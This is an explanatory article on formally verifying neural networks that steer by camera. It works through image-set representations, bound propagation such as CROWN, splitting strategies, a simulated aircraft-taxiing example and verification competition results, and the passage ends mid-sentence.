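# Formal verification of neural networks that see through a camera: modelling sets of images and the limits of the models

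## What a camera-driven system is and what a proof about it must cover

In formal verification, a program searches for a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen tools that try to verify neural networks. An annual competition has compared such tools since 2020. Networks that take their input from a camera are among the hardest to verify.

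*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three things any such proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The boundary between system and environment is well defined for a cache protocol or a device driver, but the environment of a car or an aircraft that steers by camera includes whatever may appear in front of the lens, such as markings, shadows, rain and other vehicles. Most of the difficulty in verifying camera-driven systems comes from having to specify that environment.

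### The loop from state to image to action

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), divides a camera-driven system into four parts. The camera takes a picture, and a neural network called the perception network estimates the system's state from it. The state is the short list of physical quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. A controller chooses an action from the estimate, and the dynamics (the physics of the vehicle) turn that action into a new state. Some designs merge the perception network and controller into a single network, called an end-to-end controller, that maps the image straight to an action.

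One turn of this closed loop is

$$s' = f(s, C(P(s, e))).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, $f$ is the dynamics, $P$ is the camera, and $C$ is everything between the image and the action. The letter $e$ stands for the surroundings, such as light, weather and other objects. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits $e$ from the formula, so each state has exactly one image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps $e$ as a separate input, because pictures taken from the same spot at different hours differ.

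The image is only an intermediate value in the formula, which takes a few numbers as input, computes hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and outputs a few numbers. The output $s'$ then becomes the next input $s$. An error in one estimate therefore changes where the vehicle moves, which changes the next image the camera takes.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built an example that later papers repeatedly use. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, simulated in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taxis at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport. A camera on its right wing takes one colour picture a second, at 200 by 360 pixels. A fixed procedure crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey, divides the rest into 128 boxes,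 and keeps the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. It then shifts all values so that their mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps the network work in different lighting. The result is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels.

The perception network is tiny. It has 32 ReLU units (units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise), and Julian and colleagues kept it small partly so that verification tools could handle it. It estimates two quantities, the sideways offset $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, feed these estimates into a proportional steering law, $\varphi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, where $\varphi$ is the steering angle. The aircraft then moves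 according to

$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\varphi,$$

with speed $v = 5$ m/s and a distance $L = 5$ m between front and back wheels. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and parallel to it gets $\varphi = -3.7$. That has to mean degrees, since 3.7 radians is more than half a turn, and with these constants the heading swings back by about 3.7 degrees in a second.

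In the loop formula, $s$ is the pair $(p, \theta)$, $f$ is the two equations of motion, $P$ is the wing camera and the shrinking procedure, and $C$ is the network followed by the steering law. The surroundings $e$ include the clouds, the time of day, and how far down the runway the aircraft has rolled, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a similar industrial example, TaxiNet, a network supplied by Boeing that estimates the same two errors from a wing camera and passes them to a handwritten controller.

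The aircraft must stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, so the requirement is $|p| \le 10$ at every step. A requirement that some bad state never occurs is called a safety property.

### What counts as a proof

Julian and colleagues first tested the controller with 400 ordinary simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, starting from random offsets of up to 5 m and headings of up to 20 degrees. After 20 seconds, no aircraft was much more than 1 m from the centreline. Then they used a search algorithm to disturb every image, with a cap on how far any single pixel could change. At a cap of 0.028, less than 3% of the brightness scale, the search found a sequence of 26 steps that took the aircraft past the 10 m limit. At 0.027 it found no such sequence, but one may still exist because a search can miss failures. The failure at 0.028 is real for the simulated loop,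 though an optimiser chose the disturbances and clouds or puddles might never produce them.

A proof has to cover all runs at once. In the taxiing example it would establish that

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall e_0, e_1, \ldots \in E:\quad |p_t| \le 10 \ \text{ for every } t \le T,$$

where $S_0$ is a set of starting states, $E$ is the set of surroundings that the proof admits, and $T$ is the number of steps. The set of all states that the loop can enter from $S_0$ is the reachable set. Verifiers usually cannot compute it exactly. They compute a sound over-approximation, meaning a set that certainly contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones too. Step by step, that requires

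$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s, C(P(s,e))) : s \in R_t,\ e \in E \,\}.$$

If no $R_t$ contains a state with $|p| > 10$, no run leaves the runway. Including unreachable states in $R_t$ only makes the analysis less precise, but omitting even one reachable state could hide a run in which the aircraft leaves the runway.

An example with invented numbers shows where the surplus comes from. Suppose the aircraft starts between 9.0 and 9.2 m from the centreline, pointing outwards by 1 to 1.5 degrees, and a verifier has shown that the steering angle lies between −9 and −5 degrees for every image from those states. The method of Katz and colleagues combines the extremes of each quantity. One second later the offset is at most $9.2 + 5 \sin 1.5° \approx 9.33$ m, and the heading lies between roughly −8 and −3.5 degrees. With perfect estimates, the steering law would give all of these aircraft a heading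 close to −6 degrees. The rest of the interval comes partly from perception error and partly from slack in the bounds, and the next step has to start from the whole interval.

Because the slack grows with the size of the starting set, verifiers cut that set into small boxes, or cells, and reach one of three verdicts on each. A cell is proved if the computed sets avoid the forbidden states, and refuted if a violation does follow from it. Otherwise it is unresolved. Papers define refutation differently, which matters when comparing published percentages. Akinwande and colleagues count a cell as falsified as soon as one simulated run from it fails, even if other starting states in the cell are safe. Geng and colleagues require bounds showing that every starting state in the cell fails. Katz and colleagues do not use this verdict and label every unproved cell inconclusive.

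A cell can remain unresolved without any fault in the controller or the verifier. Geng and colleagues call a cell "mixed" if it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so that no single verdict fits it, and "loose" if all its states behave alike but the computed sets have too much slack to show it. In taxiing, an aircraft 10 m out with its nose pointing outwards will be off the runway at the next step whatever the controller does, because the offset changes with the current heading, not the new one. The boundary between states that allow recovery and states that do not therefore lies somewhere inside the runway's edge, and some cells are mixed because they lie across it.

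### Costly networks and missing formulas

The first of two obstacles to using this scheme with a real camera is computational. Katz and colleagues cut each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells. Cutting each of the 128 pixels in a very small image, 8 by 16 pixels, into just two intervals would give $2^{128}$ cells, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Verifiers therefore avoid splitting pixels and compute bounds for whole sets of images, but this still takes a lot of computation. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 GPU-hours to settle every cell of an emergency-braking problem with greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Mitra and colleagues note that perception networks can have billions of parameters, and consider most realistic state-of-the-art networks beyond what verifiers can handle.

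The other obstacle is specifying which inputs the proof must cover, and no amount of computing power would remove it. Cordeiro and colleagues give the usual form of a verification query: for every input $x$, if $x$ satisfies a condition $A$, then the network's output satisfies a condition $B$. Someone has to write $A$. Engineers could do this for ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft and the field's oldest benchmark, because the networks take five measurements, such as distance and relative speeds, each with a name and a unit. One of the nine original properties, for example, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Conditions on images are harder to write because what a pixel depicts depends on all the others. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal to bring simulators into verification, writes the condition on the input as "$\forall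 x \in\ ?$" because every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do.

If we drop the condition and admit every grid of pixels, the verifier will correctly refute the taxiing property, even for a good controller. The possible 8-by-16 images include those seen from an aircraft on the far left of the runway, and if an aircraft on the far right receives them, a good controller steers it off the edge. Any controller that steers left or right depending on the image fails this test, so the test does not separate good controllers from bad ones. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same objection to giving each input its full range, and Seshia and colleagues warn that such permissive environment models overwhelm the user with spurious bug reports.

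The common alternative is too narrow. Cordeiro and colleagues report that most specifications approximate the inputs a network will receive by small regions around its training examples. The corresponding property is local robustness, which holds if the output changes by less than $\epsilon$ whenever no pixel of a known image changes by more than $\delta$. This property is precise and tools can check it, but it covers only one image at a time. Julian and colleagues point out that it does not address safety in the closed loop or determine how large a disturbance the aircraft can tolerate. A network can also satisfy it while giving nearly the same wrong estimate for every image in the region. Finally, a skid mark changes a few pixels a great deal and a change of light changes all of them together, and both take the image outside the region.

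### Why nobody can write "recognise the runway" in pixels

The condition on the output has a similar gap. Ideally, it would require the network to recognise the runway whenever one is in view. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, discusses the equivalent problem for an animal classifier. It is extraordinarily hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably no longer need the network. Breaking the concept into parts does not help either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" by legs, torso, arms and head, and finds that each of these words is as hard to tie to pixels as the original, a difficulty it calls the grounding problem.

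*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network, called a specification network, to define the objects that a property refers to. To check that a car brakes for stop signs, one trains a separate network to recognise stop signs and proves that whenever it detects one, the driving network chooses to slow down. A verifier can process this property, but the proof then depends on the recogniser, and no formula bounds the recogniser's mistakes. The proposal therefore assumes that adequate specification networks are available.

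Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system, in terms of distances and positions, instead of the perception component. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, takes the same approach. It works well in the taxiing example, where $|p| \le 10$ does not refer to pixels and the network may misjudge a picture badly as long as the aircraft stays on the runway. Mitra and colleagues observe that one can even specify correct perception this way. It is easy to write a bound on the difference between the true and estimated distances to the lane's centre, whereas nobody can realistically define lane markings by the colour density of pixels.

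This settles condition $B$ but not condition $A$. The loop formula still contains $P(s, e)$, and a verifier can only compute $R_{t+1}$ if it has some description of the images that the camera may deliver from the states in $R_t$. The question is now which images the camera can take from a given state, rather than which images look like a runway. This is a better question because it has a physical answer, though not one in closed form. Answering it also requires deciding what $E$ contains. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) borrow a term from the car industry, the operational design domain, for the conditions of place, weather, time of day and traffic in which designers intend a system to work. A proof can cover such a domain only to the extent that somebody has modelled it, and Leahy and colleagues say bluntly that it is impossible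 to model an unknown aspect of the environment. For example, if nobody thought of reflective puddles, $E$ does not contain them and the proof does not cover them.

### What stands in for the camera, and what guarantee follows

Mitra and colleagues sort the published methods by how they model perception, and the kind of guarantee depends on the model. Some researchers replace the camera and network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate, measured on labelled images. They then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway, in one case with confidence intervals. Others use a perception contract, which states what estimates the network may return for each true state. This gives a proof without probabilities, provided the network satisfies the contract. No network verifier can check that condition, because the contract refers to the true state behind each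 picture; its designers instead fit the contract to data. A related technique starts from the worst case, in which perception may return any estimate, and derives the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Geometric models of the camera and scene allow proofs that include the actual network, but only for the scene as modelled. Learned image generators also allow such proofs, but only for the images the generator can produce. Another approach adds noise learned from real data to an idealised sensor model, and its proof is only as meaningful as the noise model is accurate. Researchers also use simulators driven by Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, to make statistical estimates from sampled runs, or to build monitors that check during operation whether the system is still inside its design domain.

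## How a set of images is stored and passed through a network

Even a tiny range of camera positions produces infinitely many images, so a verifier that has a model of the camera still needs a way to represent them in finite memory. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, call a finite description of such a set an abstract image. In their example, a camera moves 10 cm sideways past a toy bulldozer. They compute a lower and an upper image, and every pixel of every image taken along that path has a value between those of the matching pixels in these two.

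The two pictures also admit spurious images, which are images the camera could not take anywhere on its path. If the network responds badly to even one of them, the proof fails, just as it would with an input condition that admits every grid of pixels.

A camera with two pixels is enough to show the problem. A bright spot slides from the left pixel to the right one as its position $t$ goes from 0 to 1, so the pixel values are

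$$x_1 = 1 - t, \qquad x_2 = t.$$

Suppose the network computes $y = x_1 + 2x_2$. For these images $y = 1 + t$, so the true outputs run from 1 to 2. In the $(x_1, x_2)$ plane, the images form a line segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and their total brightness is always 1.

### Four descriptions of the same images

The oldest description is the region used for local robustness, a ball around one image. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as

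$$B(x_0, \delta) = \{x : \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta\},$$

where $x_0$ is the known image and $\delta$, as before, usually limits how far any single pixel may change. To cover the sliding spot from its middle position, $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, the radius has to be 0.5, and the ball is then the whole unit square. Over that square $y$ runs from 0 to 3. Starting from the photograph at $t = 0$ is worse. The radius has to be 1, and $y$ runs from −2 to 4 unless the verifier separately restricts pixels to values between 0 and 1.

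A ball lets every pixel vary by the same amount. If one pixel changes from black to white, a ball large enough to include that change also lets the whole background change from black to white. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object to balls because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and a ball large enough to cover the turn includes too many other images for verification to prove anything.

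An interval image gives each pixel its own range,

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every pixel } i,$$

so a background that never changes adds no slack. This is the form of the two bulldozer pictures. It does not help with the spot, since both pixels really do take every value from 0 to 1, and the result is the unit square again. The output 0 comes from the corner $(0, 0)$, a picture with no spot, and the output 3 from $(1, 1)$, a picture with two. Each pixel's range is as narrow as it can be. What the interval image lacks is the relation between the pixels, $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

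Zonotopes and ImageStars keep such relations by building every image from a few shared ingredients:

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k.$$

Here $c$ is a centre image, the $v_j$ are basis images, and the $\alpha_j$ are weights. In a zonotope, each weight varies freely between −1 and 1. An ImageStar also allows linear constraints that tie the weights to each other, $P\alpha \le q$. The spot needs only one basis image. With $c = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $v_1 = (-0.5, 0.5)$, the formula produces exactly the true images, and the output becomes $y = 1.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$, which runs from 1 to 2. Real pixels rarely change along a straight line, and when they don't, a sound description needs extra basis images to cover each pixel's deviation from the line.

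The fourth description keeps the state itself in the formula. Each pixel has a linear lower and upper bound,

$$\underline{a}_i \cdot s + \underline{b}_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \overline{a}_i \cdot s + \overline{b}_i \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the set } S.$$

Estornell and colleagues describe images this way, and Li and colleagues use a more general version. An interval image is the special case in which all slopes are zero. For the spot, each pixel's lower and upper bounds both equal its exact value, which is $1 - t$ for one pixel and $t$ for the other. Substituting these values gives $y = 1 + t$, so $y$ ranges from 1 to 2.

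Linear bounds are loose when a pixel's brightness follows a curve. Suppose the right pixel brightened as $t^2$ instead of $t$. The closest pair of parallel lines is $t - \tfrac14 \le t^2 \le t$, with a gap of a quarter of the brightness scale. On half the range of $t$, the gap shrinks to a sixteenth. Li and colleagues state that piecewise linear bounds can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but add that accurate bounds over wide ranges remain hard to find. If a pixel's brightness jumps because the edge of one object passes in front of another, it is not continuous, and no single straight line stays close to it on both sides of the jump.

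The table gives the storage for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 30,000 values, when the state has two variables.

| Description | What it stores | Numbers stored | Output for the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | one image, one radius | 30,001 | 0 to 3 |
| Interval image | a lowest and a highest image | 60,000 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope or ImageStar, two basis images | a centre, the basis images, any constraints | 90,000 plus constraints | 1 to 2 |
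| Linear bounds | two slopes and an offset per value, below and above | 180,000 | 1 to 2 |

The third row is the optimistic case. If each of the 30,000 values needs its own basis image, storing those images in full takes 900 million numbers. Most are zero at first, but each layer of the network mixes neighbouring pixels and makes more of the numbers nonzero.

### From pixels to outputs

A network alternates affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus a constant, with activation functions such as the ReLU. Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on the output from bounds on the input. With intervals it is simple arithmetic. For an affine layer $z = Wx + b$, the smallest possible $z_j$ combines the lowest value of each input that has a positive weight with the highest value of each input that has a negative one:

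$$\underline{z}_j = \sum_{W_{ji} > 0} W_{ji}\, l_i + \sum_{W_{ji} < 0} W_{ji}\, u_i + b_j.$$

Exchanging $l$ and $u$ gives the largest. A ReLU then turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

To see what a ReLU adds to the problem, extend the two-pixel network by a hidden layer of two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5), \qquad r = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

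As the spot slides across, $r$ rises from 1 to 1.5 when the spot is in the middle, then falls back to 1. When the interval image passes through the network, the two sums lie in $[0, 3]$ and $[-1.5, 1.5]$, the ReLUs give $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 1.5]$, and the output lies in $[-3, 3]$. This range is twelve times as wide as the true one, $[1, 1.5]$. Part of the excess comes from the images with no spot or two spots. The rest comes from the last layer, which pairs $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 1.5$ to reach −3. No image produces that pair, because both units depend on the same sum.

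Linear relaxation removes this second error by carrying formulas through the layers instead of numbers. CROWN, the method on which most leading tools build, dates from 2018. It encloses each ReLU whose input $z$ may be negative or positive, $l < 0 < u$, between two straight lines:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 is valid. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no enclosure, since it either always outputs its input unchanged or always outputs zero.

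CROWN then works backwards from the output. With linear pixel bounds, $x_1 + 2x_2$ lies between 1 and 2, so the first unit always passes its input on. The second has an input $z = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and needs the two lines. Because $h_2$ enters $r$ with a negative weight, the lower bound on $r$ uses the upper line, $h_2 \le \tfrac12(z + \tfrac12)$:

$$r \;\ge\; (x_1 + 2x_2) - (x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) = 1.$$

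The upper bound on $r$ uses the lower line:

$$r \;\le\; (x_1 + 2x_2) - 2\lambda\,(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1 + t$, which can be as high as 2. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ the pixel terms cancel and the bound is 1.5, the true maximum. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

The same procedure with the same slope gives 0 to 1.5 when it starts from the interval image. A better analysis of the network can't raise that lower bound, because the picture with no spot produces $r = 0$; only a better description of the images can. For that purpose, Estornell and colleagues changed CROWN, which normally starts from a box of inputs, so that it accepts linear pixel bounds and continues the substitution down to the state. The backward pass has to run once for every neuron whose range the method needs. When an image generator is part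 of the network, the generator's last layer has a neuron for every pixel, so Geng and colleagues use a mixed forward and backward mode to avoid a separate pass for each.

An affine layer transforms an ImageStar exactly, because it can process the centre and each basis image as ordinary images. At a ReLU, a verifier can split the ImageStar in two. In the example, the second unit's input is $0.5\alpha_1$, so one piece gets the constraint $\alpha_1 \le 0$ and has $h_2 = 0$, while the other gets $\alpha_1 \ge 0$ and has $h_2 = 0.5\alpha_1$. Both pieces yield 1 to 1.5, which is exact. But each ReLU whose input can change sign may double the number of pieces, so exact analysis of a large network can take far too long.

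### Splitting the input or the neurons

When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, verifiers divide the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. They stop when they have proved the property for every part, found a real violation or run out of time.

Splitting the input narrows the range of $t$. If we cut it into $k$ equal pieces and use an interval image for each, the outputs of the original network $x_1 + 2x_2$ together cover

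$$\left[\,1 - \tfrac1k,\; 2 + \tfrac1k\,\right].$$

One piece gives a range of 0 to 3, as before. Two pieces give 0.5 to 2.5, and reducing the error to 0.01 at each end takes 100 pieces. At the same resolution, two state variables need 10,000 pieces and four need 100 million. Linear bounds need no splitting here, which is why they are usually worth the extra storage.

Splitting the pixel ranges instead of $t$ would not help in this example. The piece in which both pixels lie between 0 and 0.5 still contains the picture with no spot, and a verifier that tracks only pixel ranges cannot rule that picture out.

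Splitting a neuron means treating its on and off cases separately. With the poor slope $\lambda = 0$, the bounds on $r$ were 1 to 2. If the second unit is off, then $t \le 0.5$ and $r = 1 + t$. If it is on, then $t \ge 0.5$ and $r = 2 - t$. In both cases, the bounds on $r$ are 1 to 1.5. The verifier must use the condition $z \le 0$ or $z \ge 0$ while computing the bounds, and an extension called β-CROWN builds such conditions into bound propagation. Neuron splits can remove all the slack that comes from a ReLU network itself, but they never remove a spurious image.

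The best kind of split depends on the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes descriptions of the tools by their own developers. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both inputs and neurons at once. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets (called ImageStars when they represent images) and tries coarse approximations before it attempts the exact division into pieces.

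Methods also differ in which state variable they split. An older tool, ReluVal, halves the input with the largest product of width and gradient. Geng and colleagues argue that in a control loop with a camera, a small change in one variable may alter many pixels, while a large change in another may alter hardly any. They therefore split the variable that most changes the controller's actions in simulation, and combine this rule with a method for finding the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, 8.18% of the starting set remained unresolved at the time limit, compared with 21.88% when they halved every variable.

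### Slack that feeds on itself

In the taxiing example, each step had to start with the slack left by the last. With the sliding spot we can compute how fast that slack grows. Suppose a controller tries to keep the spot in the middle and moves it by half the remaining distance at each step:

$$u = 1.5 - y, \qquad t' = t + \tfrac12 u.$$

Since $y = 1 + t$, the spot's distance from the middle halves at each step. If it starts between 0.4 and 0.6, the width of the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.0125 after four steps.

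Even with exact linear pixel bounds, a verifier that stores only boxes overestimates the range. It finds $y$ between 1.4 and 1.6 and $u$ between −0.1 and 0.1, then adds the extremes and puts $t'$ between 0.35 and 0.65. This computed range is 1.5 times as wide as before, although the true range has halved. After four steps the computed range is 1.01 wide, slightly wider than the whole picture. With interval pixels, each step multiplies the width by 2.5, so the range exceeds the picture after two steps.

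The error arises in the addition, which combines a spot on the far right with a push to the right, although the controller pushes left from there. A verifier that keeps the relation $u = 0.5 - t$ and substitutes it into the equation for $t'$ gets the exact range, 0.45 to 0.55. In systems with several state variables, a box also loses the relations between those variables. In the taxiing example, an aircraft further to the left of the centreline will usually have turned further to the right, but a box around all reachable offsets and headings also contains the opposite combination, and the verifier has to allow for it in the next step.

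Geng and colleagues and Estornell and colleagues both advance one box at a time. Estornell and colleagues measured the slack this introduces on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and moving a two-link arm. They defined slack as the gap between the computed box and the nearest of many sampled states, and it grew with the number of steps in every setting. For the two-link arm, it grew faster with images of 100 by 100 pixels than with images of 25 by 25 or 50 by 50. This difference may come from the controllers rather than the image size, because each resolution had a separately trained controller and some may behave more erratically than others. Geng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining slack in their benchmarks to the vision part of the loop. Smaller starting cells reduce the slack. Unrolling several control steps into a single query also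 reduces it, because this preserves the relations between steps, but it makes the network much deeper.

### Which image networks the tools can settle

The annual competition shows most systematically what these methods can do. In each instance, a tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or produce an input that violates it. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines the optimised slopes and neuron splits described above. It also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) observed that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, and Ladner and colleagues report the same for 2026.

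The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the image benchmarks in 2026. "Free inputs" are the input values that the property allows to vary.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifiers for 32×32 colour images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
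| TinyImageNet | classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | full-size photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Traffic signs | classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| cGAN | image generator plus distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
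| LinearizeNN | image generator plus taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every instance for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only about three fifths of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000, whose attention layers are harder to bound. The changes to the image that a property allows matter at least as much as the type of layer. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer properties let every pixel vary, though only by 1/255 of the brightness scale.

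MetaRoom comes closest to a moving camera. It moves a virtual camera through a scanned room, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gives these ranges to the tools as interval images. It reports a 99% success rate, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns 0.00025 degrees. If the 128 offset cells in the taxiing study of Katz and colleagues span the runway's 20 m, each is about 16 cm wide, which is thousands of times the distance MetaRoom's camera moves. The result therefore shows that tools can process interval images of 32 by 56 pixels when the intervals are extremely narrow.

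The two benchmarks with an image generator in front of the network avoid this difficulty, because their free inputs are a few state and noise variables and the pixels are intermediate values. LinearizeNN contains the taxiing network of Katz and colleagues. In each instance, the property to verify is that, within a small region, the steering output stays inside a band around a linear formula. The instances do not test whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

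LinearizeNN also shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN with optimised slopes and never splits, proved 14 of the 59 provable instances. Agate, an unfinished tool that splits inputs but propagates plain intervals, proved none. Eight tools that combine tighter bounds with splitting settled all 60 instances. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so hardware may explain part of the gap.

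The percentages do not describe typical images, because the benchmark's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that plain CROWN could verify and are therefore harder than a random sample. Another 2026 benchmark gives unfiltered figures for classifiers that were trained specifically to be easy to verify. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The best classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. The tool proved for 66.0% of all test images that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the correct label, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. On TinyImageNet, the proved share was about 28% for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

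A reported proof can also be wrong. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's makers had excluded images for which they could find a violation, so it can't show whether the extra proofs are wrong, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track. SobolBox, which searches by sampling, matched the best tools on LinearizeNN even though its developer describes its positive verdicts as unsound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track and finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

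Even a correct algorithm usually reasons about exact real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic. The 2025 organisers found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, so a violation on one machine could disappear on another. In 2026 they accepted reported violations whose outputs fell short of an actual violation by no more than 0.0001, but did not let these overrule another tool's proof. Eventually they want tools to provide proofs with their verdicts.

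## Proofs about transformations of a known image

The simplest camera model shifts, turns, stretches or recolours a single photograph, without modelling the lens or the scene. The image set is every picture this can produce. Most proofs of this kind aim to show that a classifier gives the same label to the whole set. Recent papers extend the idea to control loops and to networks that locate points on an aircraft.

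Pixel-change balls are too loose for camera movements. If a camera has 100 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, a one-degree turn shifts the picture sideways by about two pixels, so each pixel takes the value of one two places away. In a scene with texture, almost every pixel changes, and one on the border between a black tyre and a white line may go from 0 to 1. A ball that includes the turned picture needs a radius of 1, and it contains every possible image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because a ball of that size around any picture contains the uniformly grey one in which all pixels equal 0.5. A classifier gives the grey picture only one label, so it can't keep the right label throughout the balls around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

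But the angle alone determines the whole change, so a verifier that works with the angle has to check only a one-dimensional family of images.

### Moving, interpolating and recolouring

A geometric transformation computes each pixel of the new picture in three steps:

$$\tilde{x}(i,j) = \gamma\; I\big(T_\mu^{-1}(i,j)\big) + \beta.$$

The spatial map $T_\mu$ moves points of the picture, and $\mu$ sets the amount, for example an angle. The formula uses the inverse of $T_\mu$ to find which point of the original ends up at position $(i,j)$ in the new picture. That point usually falls between pixels, so the interpolation $I$ takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The last step multiplies the result by a contrast factor $\gamma$ and adds a brightness shift $\beta$.

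Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), work through one pixel of a handwritten digit. The origin is at the image's centre, and neighbouring pixels are two units apart. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the pixel at $(5, 1)$ takes its value from the point $(2.83, 4.24)$ in the original, where the weighted average of the four neighbouring pixels is about 0.30. As the angle changes, the source point moves along an arc, from one group of four neighbours to the next. The pixel's value therefore follows a curve made of many smooth pieces, and a verifier has to enclose such a curve for every pixel.

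### DeepG, Semantify-NN and what followed

Before 2019, the available method used intervals to pass the range of angles through the formula one operation at a time. The bounds get looser at each operation, as they do between the layers of a network. DeepG, built by Balunović and colleagues, treats the whole formula as a single function of $\mu$ and fits straight lines to it.

It first samples the pixel above at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, which gives values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays at or below all five points with the smallest average gap, which is $1.07 - 0.90\mu$. This is not yet a sound bound, because the line may rise above the curve between or beyond the samples. At 45 degrees (about 0.79 radians), for example, the line gives 0.36, but the pixel's true value is about 0.30.

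The next step bounds the largest violation, that is, the maximum of

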